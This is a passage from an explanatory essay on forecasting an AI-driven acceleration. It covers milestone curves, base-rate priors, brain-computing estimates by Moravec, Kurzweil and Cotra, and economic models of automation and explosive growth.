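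Compilers are likely to space events in this way because they know more about recent times and can tell recent changes apart more easily. Someone who made such a list in 1500 would have found a singularity close to 1500. Panov himself calculated a date of 2004 from his list, which he published at about that time. Two compilers who use different sources still share this bias if both look back from about 2000. The nearly perfect fit is also less impressive than it seems, because the gaps range from decades to billions of years, so getting one gap wrong by a factor of two barely affects the fit.

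How fast progress appears also depends on whether a list merges or splits events. Modis notes that his dates generally represent an average of clustered events. One of his milestones combines the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War and Sputnik. Listed separately, these would be only a few years apart and would make progress in the mid-twentieth century look far faster.

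If Korotayev's curve had continued, there would have been between four and five turning points from 2000 to 2026, each comparable with writing or the industrial revolution. Korotayev instead reads 2027–2029 as the point around which acceleration gives way to a long slowdown, as it did for population growth, and he thinks the slowdown has already begun. Sergey Grinchenko, another Russian researcher, had put the singularity of a similar series in 1981 and also saw the years after it as a period of slowdown.

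### Modis's case for a slowdown

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis fitted two curves to thirteen sets of milestones: an exponential and a logistic, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. He preferred the logistic, which implied that the rate of change had already reached its maximum.

*The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) applies the method to 14 milestones, from the taming of fire to AI. Modis defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, the complexity each adds is inversely proportional to the gap that follows it. He dates the internet to 1995 and AI to 2023, 28 years later. The nuclear-age cluster came 46 years before the internet, so the internet would have added about 1.6 times as much complexity as that cluster.

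Modis fits these values with a bell-shaped curve, the slope of a logistic, that peaks between the internet and AI. The curve places the next milestone in about 2050 and the one after it about 35 years later. He also connects the peak to population. On his curves, annual population growth in absolute numbers peaked in 1997, about 23 to 25 years before complexity did, which is roughly how long a newborn takes to become a productive adult. He does not claim that this proves causation.

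The downward half of Modis's bell curve is entirely extrapolation, because none of the 13 gaps between his milestones is longer than the one before it. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that his earlier data could be either the first half of a logistic curve or a sequence leading to a singularity. Modis describes the method as approximate and the choice of milestones as subjective, though he checked his choices with Nobel laureates and other scientists. *Homo sapiens* appears before the taming of fire in the older list and after it in the new one.

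Modis revisited his first forecast about twenty years later. The exponential curve had predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. Their absence seemed to favour the logistic curve, which put the next milestone at about 2033. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, then counted AI as a milestone, and his 2026 paper dates it to 2023, ten years ahead of the logistic forecast. Someone who counted the smartphone could equally have reported a milestone close to 2008.

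Modis also argues more generally, without relying on a list of milestones, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that every natural process that grows exponentially turns out to be following an S-curve. But an S-curve can accelerate sharply before it levels off, and a new curve can begin when an old one flattens.

### Laplace's rule and the first year of AI research

The simplest base-rate forecast is based on how long people have tried to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) without success, rather than on past accelerations. It applies a rule that the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for events whose probability is unknown. If an event has failed to happen n times in a row, the chance that it happens next time is 1/(n + 2).

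AI research conventionally dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. After 70 years without AGI, the rule gives a 1/72 chance of success in the next year and a 71/72 chance of failure. If that year fails too, the chance of failure in the following one is 72/73. The chance of 34 more failures, up to 2060, is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 104/105 = 71/105

or about 68%. This leaves a 32% chance of AGI by 2060. The same calculation for 2070 gives 1 − 71/115, or 38%.

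Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He rejects the plain version of Laplace's rule because in 1956 it would have implied a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast, and a rule that starts out too optimistic remains too optimistic after decades of failure. The result also depends on an arbitrary unit of time. If each month, rather than each year, counts as one attempt, the chance of success in the first ten years rises to 99%.

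Davidson therefore chooses the first-year chance separately. If that chance is 1/N, the chance of success after n failures is 1/(N + n) in his standard version. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. The next table applies this formula from 2026, counting each calendar year as one attempt.

| First-year chance | By 2060, counting from 1956 | By 2060, counting from 2000 | By 2070, counting from 1956 | By 2070, counting from 2000 |
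|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 32% | 56% | 38% | 62% |
| 1/100 | 17% | 21% | 21% | 26% |
| 1/300 | 8% | 9% | 11% | 12% |
| 1/1000 | 3% | 3% | 4% | 4% |

Davidson considers 2000 as an alternative start because computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable at about that time. The start date matters a lot under Laplace's rule but very little if the initial yearly chance is 1/300. Someone who starts with that estimate already expects AGI to take centuries, so 70 years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1/370.

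### Which events are similar enough?

Davidson's central estimate for the first-year chance is 1/300, and he favours a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He bases this on several reference classes, or groups of events similar enough to AGI to be a guide. He finds ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build the most informative class. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but he adjusts for the fact that they all succeeded. His cautious estimate from this class is a 25% chance of success within a century, which is equivalent to a first-year chance of about 1/300. His optimistic estimate is a first-year chance of 1/50. Notable mathematical conjectures have the best data of any class and give about 1/170, but Davidson thinks solving one has little in common with building AGI. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and says others could reasonably differ from his numbers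 by a factor of three or more.

Davidson's estimate also depends on what counts as one attempt to develop AGI. With his central first-year chance, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 4% if an attempt is a calendar year, 8% if it is a fixed percentage increase in total research work, and 15% if it is a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used for the largest AI systems. The last two figures are higher because he expected research work and computing power to rise quickly, which would mean more attempts in the same years. A late start date and a high first-year chance raise the computing figure to 28%.

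His overall estimate gives 30% weight to each of the three measures and 10% to the possibility that AGI can never be built. The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Plausible alternatives for 2100 range from 5% to 35%, so none of these forecasts has a median date this century.

Davidson meant these numbers as a starting point that leaves out how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving. In 2021, he thought this omission made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. AI has improved so much since then that the omission could now make them too low.

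The base rate from Hanson's transitions also depends heavily on whether it is measured per year or per doubling of world output. Two transitions in two million years make the chance of another by 2060 about 0.003%. But the same two transitions occurred within about 26 doublings of world output. At 3% annual growth, output will double about one and a half times by 2060, which makes the chance about 11%. Similarly, when Davidson counted attempts at AGI from 5000 BCE, the chance of AGI by 2036 fell to about 0.2%, because each ancient year counted as much as a modern one. He recommends giving more weight to years with more people, economic growth or technological progress. That favours the 11% figure, though it still rests on only two events.

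## Trends in computing power

Davidson used computing power only as one way of counting attempts at AGI, but another group of forecasts is based on it. These forecasts estimate how much computing a human mind needs, extend the past trend in the price of computing, and find the year in which enough becomes affordable. If a mind needs a million times as much computing as a given sum buys today, the price has to halve about 20 times, so the wait is 20 times the halving time. The result is a date for the hardware needed for human-level AI, which could cause an acceleration.

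### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his estimate on the retina, a part of the nervous system whose job is well understood and resembles that of robot-vision programs. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reckoned that the retina detects edges and movement at a million points about ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

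100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives an estimate of 100 trillion (10^14) instructions a second for the whole brain. This assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computing for its size as the retina does.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips did the work of an ordinary computer running 3 trillion instructions a second, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody has measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

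Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, reports that computing power doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s. For the price trend, he used 150 calculators and computers built between 1900 and 1997. A personal computer in 1997 ran a little over 100 million instructions a second, about a millionth of what he thought a computer would need to match a brain. The date when computers reach that speed depends on which doubling time continues.

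| Doubling time | Year a personal computer matches the brain estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 2017 |
| 18 months | 2027 |
| 2 years | 2037 |
| 2.5 years | 2047 |

Moravec himself predicted that a computer as powerful as the human brain would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. He expected supercomputers to be powerful enough much earlier, within about ten years of his forecast, but he based his date on the cheaper machine because he thought nobody would use one worth tens of millions of dollars for work that a person could do.

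His estimates had changed a good deal by then. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, gives the history himself.

| Period | Operations a second for a brain | What he expected |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | 1 trillion | A million linked chips within ten years, given an effort like the Apollo programme |
| End of the 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer in about 20 years, given an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
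| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

His estimate of the computing power required rose a hundredfold in 25 years, and his predicted date moved from the 1980s to 2030. The date moved partly because he first predicted when a national project could afford the hardware and later when a household could, which would take much longer. But the hundredfold rise came from redoing the same kind of estimate more carefully, which suggests how uncertain the estimate was.

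Moravec also argued that AI had disappointed people for so long because its programs had too little computing power. Computers became far cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but AI research budgets shrank as fast, and researchers went from machines worth $10 million to workstations worth $10,000. A typical AI program therefore ran at about a million instructions per second throughout those 30 years, which Moravec compared to the brain of an insect. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked ideas, joking that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. The disagreement over whether AI lacks hardware or understanding recurs in later forecasts of this kind.

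### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, reached a higher estimate by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. The result, 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, is 200 times Moravec's figure. He thought the difference hardly mattered, because if computing power doubles every year, an error of a factor of 100 moves the date by less than seven years. With a doubling time of 2.5 years, though, the same error moves it by almost 17 years.

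Kurzweil's price trend covers 49 machines and five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the steady rise in the number of transistors on a chip, describes only integrated circuits, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019. He argued that each technology follows an S-curve that flattens when engineers have exhausted the method, and that a new technology then takes over, so the combined curve keeps rising. This is his answer to Modis, who argues that every exponential turns out to be an S-curve. His answer depends on a new technology being ready each time, and the evidence for that is the four earlier transitions.

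Kurzweil also found that the doubling time had shortened, from three years before 1950 to two years in the 1950s and early 1960s and one year by 2001. He explained this with a simple model. The power of computers depends on what engineers know, and better computers help them learn more, which by itself gives ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises exponentially. The curve he fitted to the twentieth-century data is

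calculations a second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

By this forecast, $1,000 buys the computing power of one human brain in about 2023, and that of all human brains together, 2 × 10^26 calculations a second, in about 2049. From 2000 onwards he counted the simpler calculations used in neural networks, which he assumed were at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. That switch makes the forecast dates several years earlier.

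The curve never reaches infinity, as Kurzweil accepts, and neither does output in Ord's example of an economy whose growth rate grows exponentially. Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean a stretch of the curve so steep that people without enhanced minds couldn't follow what was happening.

Kurzweil applied the same idea to technology as a whole. He claimed that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 rate. Unlike calculations per dollar, technological progress in general has no agreed unit of measurement. Doubling every decade would also bring the rate to about 20 times its 2000 level by 2045 without a several-fold jump within any few years, so the sharp break in his forecast has to come from AI.

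### What happens in 2029 and what happens in 2045

Kurzweil dates human-level AI to 2029 because he expected the software to take longer than the hardware. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by about 2020 and the software of intelligence to be "largely mastered" nine years later. He set the singularity later, in 2045, because the machine intelligence created in that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

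AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation. The book estimates that a human brain performs about 10^16 calculations a second, so ten billion people perform 10^26. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy enough computing power to match all ten billion. The world would be spending $1 trillion a year on computing, a billion times as much, and so would add a billion times humanity's capacity every year.

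By the same reasoning, the world would already be adding as much computing capacity each year in the early 2030s as all human brains contain. Kurzweil did not count this as the singularity because intelligence would not yet have expanded profoundly enough. AI Impacts finds it unclear why a billion should be the threshold, or why the events of the early 2030s would not be disruptive in themselves. If machines can do everything people can in 2029 and match humanity's total capacity a few years later, research would presumably speed up in the 2030s. 2045 therefore works better as an upper limit on his forecast of acceleration than as its start.

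The date also requires a very rapid fall in the price of computing. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^19 calculations a second in 2030, or a thousand brains' worth of computing. To reach 10^26 by 2045, that figure would have to double another 23 times in 15 years, or once every eight months. At one doubling a year, it would reach 10^26 in 2053. At one every 2.5 years, the pace that Ajeya Cotra assumed in the 2020 forecast described below, it would take until about 2088.

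Kurzweil has nevertheless kept both dates. He repeated them in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay on AI forecasts, still attributes them to him. His description of 2045 has changed, however. The essay quotes him as saying that people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, while in a 2024 interview he spoke of a millionfold.

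### Allen's objection about software

Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient", and his critics agree that it is not enough by itself. He expected the rest to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain. He argued that the resolution of brain scanners and the amount of data they produced were both doubling every year, and that working models followed soon after the data. He predicted that scientists would have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s.

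Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen disputed this step in 2011, arguing that software improves more slowly than hardware and that brain science runs into what he called a complexity brake. The more deeply researchers study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for each further step, so understanding slows down even as data pile up. The neuroscientist David Linden similarly argued that Kurzweil had confused collecting data about the brain with understanding it. As AI Impacts notes, settling the matter would require better measures of progress in neuroscience, and Kurzweil's argument includes no comparison, in years, of the speed of software and hardware progress.

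Kurzweil replied that the brain is less complicated than it looks. The genome has to contain the brain's design but is far too small to specify every connection, so much of the brain must consist of repeated patterns that learn from experience. Moravec had made much the same observation in his 1998 paper, comparing the brain's 100 billion neurons with the few billion bits in the genome.

Allen was right about brain science, since neuroscientists still have no working model of the whole human brain in 2026. But AI advanced without one. Developers trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of text, and the networks acquired abilities that nobody had programmed into them or copied from a brain scan. Kurzweil's 2001 essay also proposed training massive neural networks and having computers read the world's literature, though he found reverse-engineering the brain more compelling. So he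 was wrong about how the software would probably arrive, but much closer than Allen on whether it would keep up with the hardware. The limit Allen described could still apply to abilities that current AI systems lack, if those need a theory of the mind and not only more training.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil each derived one date from a single estimate of the brain's computing power. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, replaced the single estimate with a probability distribution. Her forecast, which she circulated with the post *Draft report on AI timelines*, is for transformative AI. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Episode 7.5 Forecasting Transformative AI Ajeya Cotra*, she described this as AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster, so her forecast addresses an acceleration more directly than Moravec's did.

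She also asked a different question about computing. Moravec and Kurzweil estimated what a mind needs in order to run. Cotra estimated what developers need in order to train one, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training takes far more, because the system has to work through a huge number of examples. Her "biological anchors" are several guesses at the total:

- The lifetime anchor is the computing that a human brain does between birth and adulthood. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so Moravec's brain estimate gives 10^23 FLOP and Kurzweil's about 10^25. Cotra's central value is about 10^24.
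- The neural-network anchors assume a network that does about as much computing each second as a brain, trained on as much data as the trend from existing networks suggests.
- The genome anchor assumes a network with about as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes of information.
- The evolution anchor is the computing done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors since the first neurons, about 10^41 FLOP.

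The range from 10^24 to 10^41 spans a factor of 100 million billion. Cotra gave each anchor a spread of values and a weight. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, the weights add up to 90%, and the remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low. The weighted mixture gives the probability that a given amount of computing would be enough.

To turn computing requirements into dates, she forecast three trends: hardware gets cheaper, so a dollar buys more FLOP; algorithms improve, so each FLOP achieves more; and developers become willing to spend more on a single training run. Together these determine the largest affordable run in each year. If that run is 10^33 FLOP in some year, and the mixture gives a 45% chance that 10^33 is enough, then the chance of affordable transformative AI by that year is 45%.

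### One anchor worked through

The neural-network anchors depend heavily on what Cotra called the effective horizon length, which is how long the system must act before it can learn whether it did well. A program that predicts the next word finds out almost at once. A program that learns to manage research projects might need hours or days of work for one piece of feedback. The computing required for training is roughly

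FLOP per second of activity × horizon in seconds × number of training examples

Cotra's short-horizon anchor has an average horizon of about 32 seconds. With that horizon, training a network that uses 10^16 FLOP per second (Kurzweil's estimate for the brain) on 22 trillion examples (the median in her report) would take 10^16 × 32 × 2.2 × 10^13, or about 7 × 10^30 FLOP. She estimates that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so the run would have cost about $70 trillion, not far from the world's annual output.

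Cotra assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the computing required in about the same time. Together, these trends halve the cost every 15 months. Cutting the cost from $70 trillion to $10 billion takes almost 13 halvings, or 16 years, which gives 2036. The table repeats this calculation for other horizons, keeping the budget at $10 billion for simplicity.

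| Horizon | Training run, in FLOP | Cost in 2020 | Year it costs $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 × 10^29 | $2 trillion | 2030 |
| 32 seconds | 7 × 10^30 | $70 trillion | 2036 |
| 3 hours | 2 × 10^33 | $24,000 trillion | 2046 |

A budget ten times larger brings each date forward by about four years. If each row has a 30% chance of being right, and "none of these" has 10%, the probability of transformative AI reaches 30% in 2030, 60% in 2036 and 90% in 2046, with a median of 2036. Cotra's median was later because she thought the horizon was more likely to be hours than seconds, and because the genome and evolution anchors require more computation.

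Her full model gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten. The match with Johansen and Sornette's 2052 is a coincidence, since the two methods share no data. Her personal median was 2050. Hadshar reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute put some superforecasters' inputs into her model, the chance by 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20%.

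### The 2022 revision

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her earlier figure for 2036 was 15%, so her odds for that date roughly tripled. This implies that she considered what she had learned since 2020 about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

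Her most important reason was that she now thought it would be enough for AI to automate most of the work of AI research. She had previously imagined a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can, above all scientific research, but she now expected the rest of those abilities to follow soon after. For example, if human researchers would need ten years to get from automated AI research to an automated scientist, automated researchers working ten times as fast would need one year.

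This also shortened the horizon. Cotra had thought that a transformative system must learn unfamiliar skills efficiently, and that training this ability would need examples lasting hours. Writing code for AI research is a narrower job with plenty of data and quick feedback. She therefore put substantial weight on the possibility that training would need only about as much computation as a brain-sized language model, which is close to the one-second row of the table. Moving from the three-hour row to the 32-second row brings the date forward by ten years. Her revision was also ten years, but it had several causes.

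Cotra's figure for how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 was almost ten times too low, and correcting it makes the date in the worked example another four years earlier. Progress on some benchmarks had also been faster than forecast. However, a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, known as Chinchilla, supported a later date. It found that training data should grow in proportion to the size of a network, while Cotra had assumed that it grows with size to the power 0.8. A network 1,000 times larger would then need 1,000 times as much data, rather than about 250 times.

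She expected to keep revising her forecast and acknowledged that social pressures could affect the revisions. She might change it too little because a large revision would make her earlier forecast look bad, or too much because most of her friends expected AI soon and criticised her only for being too slow. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a second Astral Codex Ten review, published in February 2026, supposes that her dates have moved earlier since 2022 but gives no newer figure.

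### What the data overtook

The February 2026 review compares Cotra's three trends with what happened, using a 2025 assessment by John Crox based on Epoch AI data. Cotra was close on the price of hardware and on how much companies would spend, which is impressive for a forecast made before the boom in data centres. She left out the length of training runs, which has also grown. According to the Epoch figures in the review, the computing used for frontier training runs grows 3.6-fold a year.

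She greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, expecting efficiency to improve by about 30% a year. Epoch's figure is 200%, a tripling. Over ten years, 30% a year makes the same hardware 14 times as effective, while a yearly tripling makes it 59,000 times as effective. Changing only this rate in the worked example moves the 32-second row from 2036 to 2026 and the three-hour row from 2046 to 2031.

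Cotra had warned in the report that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained a series of image classifiers until each matched AlexNet, a well-known system from 2012. The best method in 2019 needed 44 times less computing than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of about 2.5 years. She reasoned that researchers can aim directly at an image benchmark but not yet at a transformative task, which might also need progress on several problems at once. The adjustment was sensible but went in the wrong direction. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks and is slowest on easy ones such as matching AlexNet, where most of the gains have already been made.

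Her worry still applies to Epoch's tripling, which also comes from tasks that people can measure. Efficiency may be improving more slowly at whatever ends up transforming the economy.

These growth rates allow a rough comparison between current AI training runs and the anchors. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Six years of growth at 3.6-fold a year gives about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, well above all three values for the lifetime anchor. If better algorithms are also counted, a 2026 training run is equivalent to about 4.5 × 10^29 FLOP at 2020 efficiency, twice the value in the one-second row of the table. At the same pace, training runs would reach the 32-second value in 2027 and the three-hour value in about 2030.

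Developers have already passed some of the anchors without a tenfold rise in economic growth. The lifetime anchor looks refuted, at least as an estimate of the computing power that training takes with 2020 methods, and few people had put much weight on it. It is too early to judge the one-second row, because an AI system could be capable enough well before its effects show up in world output. The dates for the other rows assume that spending keeps rising. A 3.6-fold yearly increase doubles computing power every six or seven months, slightly faster than Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 requires, but he expected the growth to come from falling prices. Companies have achieved it largely by buying more hardware, and their budgets can't grow faster than the economy for long.

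### Does the brain's computing matter at all?

*Biological Anchors* recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the dangers of advanced AI, rejects the whole method of estimating AI's computing needs from the brain's. He argues that a brain and an AI system use computing in different ways, so the amount one uses is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. In his view, the FLOP needed for intelligence depend on the algorithm, and a good enough idea could cut them by any factor.

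The record on algorithms partly supports him. If the computing needed for a given result falls by two-thirds every year, it falls about 700-fold in six years, and an anchor in FLOP soon describes only how people would have done the job in 2020. But most of the improvement since then has been of the kind Cotra assumed. Developers trained similar networks on more and more computing, the networks kept improving, and researchers could express the benefit of new ideas as a multiple of the computing saved. The February review credits her with this and argues that her anchors fit both how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go, though the second point is more an impression than a measurement.

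Cotra put an 80% chance on the premise that scaling up the methods of 2020, with a large but not astronomical amount of computing, would produce a transformative system. She did not claim that the anchors measure intelligence, and she limited the range of years over which people should trust the result. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, she expects the model to give too high a probability for the next few years, when data, testing or regulation could hold AI back even if the computing is affordable. For dates 50 years away, she expects the probability to be too low, because someone would probably have found an entirely different route by then. For dates about 10 to 50 years ahead, she was unsure which error was larger and used the output as a rough estimate.

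*Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* summarises an April 2020 review in which Roodman mainly criticised the report's "ecumenical" approach, which gives every anchor a share of the probability. Suppose one anchor gives 10^30 FLOP and another 10^36, with equal uncertainty. A mixture assigns each a probability of one half. But if they are two noisy measurements of the same quantity, the usual rule is to average the exponents, which gives about 10^33 and a narrower range. A mixture makes sense if one anchor is right and the others are mistaken, but nobody knows whether that is the case. At Cotra's original rates, a shift from 10^30 to 10^33 FLOP moves the date by about 12 years.

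## Economic models of automation and growth

Cotra's forecast assumes that a capable enough AI system would make the economy grow about ten times faster. Growth economists separately study how much faster output would grow if machines could do most or all human work. Many of their models give a condition for explosive growth but no date. The few that give a date depend on an assumption about how quickly automation will spread.

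### Machines that replace workers

Investment usually has diminishing returns. A firm that buys every employee a second computer gains less from it than from the first, because it still has the same number of employees. If machines could also do the employees' work, a new machine would not need a person to use it. Doubling the machines would double output, and the firm could spend the extra output on more machines. In their review of this research, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) describe such capital as able to "self-replicate".

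In the simplest case, machines do everything and output is Y = BK, where K is the value of all capital and B is the output that each dollar of capital yields in a year. If people invest a share s of output, and a share δ of the capital wears out each year, then

growth rate of output = sB − δ + growth rate of B

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses typical values for a rich economy: 20% of output is invested, 5% of capital wears out each year, and the capital stock is worth 2.5 years of output, so B, the annual output per unit of capital, is 0.4. If B stays constant, the fully automated economy grows by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year, so replacing every worker would not by itself make growth explosive. At the same investment rate, 30% growth requires a B of 1.75, which means that a machine produces output worth its purchase price in about seven months.

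If machines instead keep improving, so that B rises by 10% a year, growth starts at 13% and passes 30% after 12 years, because better machines produce more output to invest in further machines. The growth rate rises roughly exponentially, so output stays finite at every date, as in Ord's example.

AI could also do research, which would let capital "self-improve", in Trammell and Korinek's phrase. More output would then fund more research, which would raise B and so increase output again. This second loop can make output grow hyperbolically, reaching infinity at a finite date.

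Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) identifies three ways AI could speed up growth about tenfold. First, an AI workforce that grows with output would restore the feedback loop between output and the workforce, which broke when richer families stopped having more children. Second, that workforce could grow very fast, because companies can build machines more quickly than people can raise children. Third, switching many tasks from people to machines within a few years would produce a burst of growth, even if growth slowed again afterwards.

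### Why a few slow tasks can hold back the rest

Suppose making a product takes 100 hours of work, one hour on each of 100 tasks. AI makes 90 of the tasks free and instant, but the other ten take as long as before. Each product now takes ten hours, so the same workforce can make ten times as many, provided everyone can move to the remaining tasks. After that, output per worker grows only as fast as people get better at those ten tasks.

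Economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who studied why services such as teaching take up a growing share of spending. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones apply it to AI and suggest that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

The slow tasks in this example limit how far output can rise, and their effect on growth depends on how long the rise takes. The tenfold gain adds about 4.7% a year to output if it takes 50 years, and about 29% a year if it takes nine. A bottleneck of one task in ten therefore allows nearly explosive growth for most of a decade, but not indefinitely.

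Real firms can also change the mix of tasks. Economists measure how easily they can do so with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At 0, every product needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, as above. Between 0 and 1, plenty of one task partly makes up for a shortage of another, but output stays finite however abundant the rest become. At 1 or above, making even one task infinitely productive makes output infinite. If tasks that account for a share s of costs become free and nothing else changes, Jones and Tonetti show that output is multiplied by

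(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table applies this to the case where s is 90%. It assumes that people do all the work at the start and that every task costs the same. In the last column, each slow task has ten times as many people working on it, which raises output by another factor of ten.

| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | Output if nobody moves to the slow tasks | Output if everybody does |
|---|---|---|
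| 0 | Unchanged | 10 times |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 and cite a 2025 estimate by Young of 0.4 to 0.5 for a related quantity, the elasticity between capital and labour. Raising the value from 0.3 to 0.5 almost quadruples the gain in either column, so small differences in the estimate matter a great deal when most tasks become free.

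Infinite productivity raises output much less when it is confined to a few tasks. Software makes up about 2% of American output, and with an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3, infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at a third of output and calculate that if AI did all of it with infinite productivity, output would rise by only 18%.

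That 18% excludes anything the displaced workers might produce in other jobs. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and were as productive as the people already there, the same production function would give a gain of about 48%. Retraining that many people would be slow, and some would not manage it, so the true figure probably lies between the two. Even a 48% gain would be a one-time increase, far too small for a long period of explosive growth.

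### Cheap computing and the demand for it

Consumers' choices can impose the same limit. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) responded to a recent debate about AI and growth by noting that he had worked out the relevant analysis in 2005, when he reviewed Kurzweil's book. Computing had improved enormously by then, while transport had barely changed. He could have downloaded many other books in minutes, but his copy of Kurzweil's took six weeks to arrive from the United States, about as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's day.

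*The singularity and the knife-edge*, a September 2005 post by Quiggin, describes two ways cheaper computing could affect growth. If computing power doubles every two years, it becomes about a thousand times cheaper in twenty. People might then use computers for much the same things as before, at almost no cost, and computing would contribute less and less to growth. Or digital technology might take over one industry after another, and each would start to improve as fast as computers. Quiggin's example is communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5% a year to 70% around 1990, at least for whatever could be digitised.

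The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand for computing, which is the percentage increase in the quantity people buy when the price falls by 1%. Suppose computing starts at 1% of all spending and becomes a thousand times cheaper while the rest of the economy stays the same size. With an elasticity of 0.5, spending on computing falls by a factor of 32, to about 0.03% of the original total; with an elasticity of 1.5, it rises by the same factor, to 32%. Only an elasticity very close to 1 keeps computing's share steady and lets growth continue at about 3%, which Quiggin calls a knife-edge. In 2005 he thought the elasticity was slightly above 1.

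William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) is best known for its supply-side tests, but it also tests the demand side by comparing prices with spending in 89 categories of American consumption since 1929. Goods whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending, which reduced overall growth by about 0.1% a year. An exception was information technology, whose share rose as it became cheaper. Past data therefore give no sign that cheap goods in general come to dominate the economy, but they don't rule this out for computing.

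The elasticity also depends on what computers can do. A company has little use for a thousand times as many spreadsheets, but it might buy much more computing if each extra unit could do an employee's job. Sufficiently capable AI could move the economy from Quiggin's first case to his second, and forecasters could not have predicted this from past demand for computing.

### The conditions for explosive growth

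If slow tasks limit output, automating all of them would remove the limit. Aghion and colleagues found that growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth relies on the same possibility.

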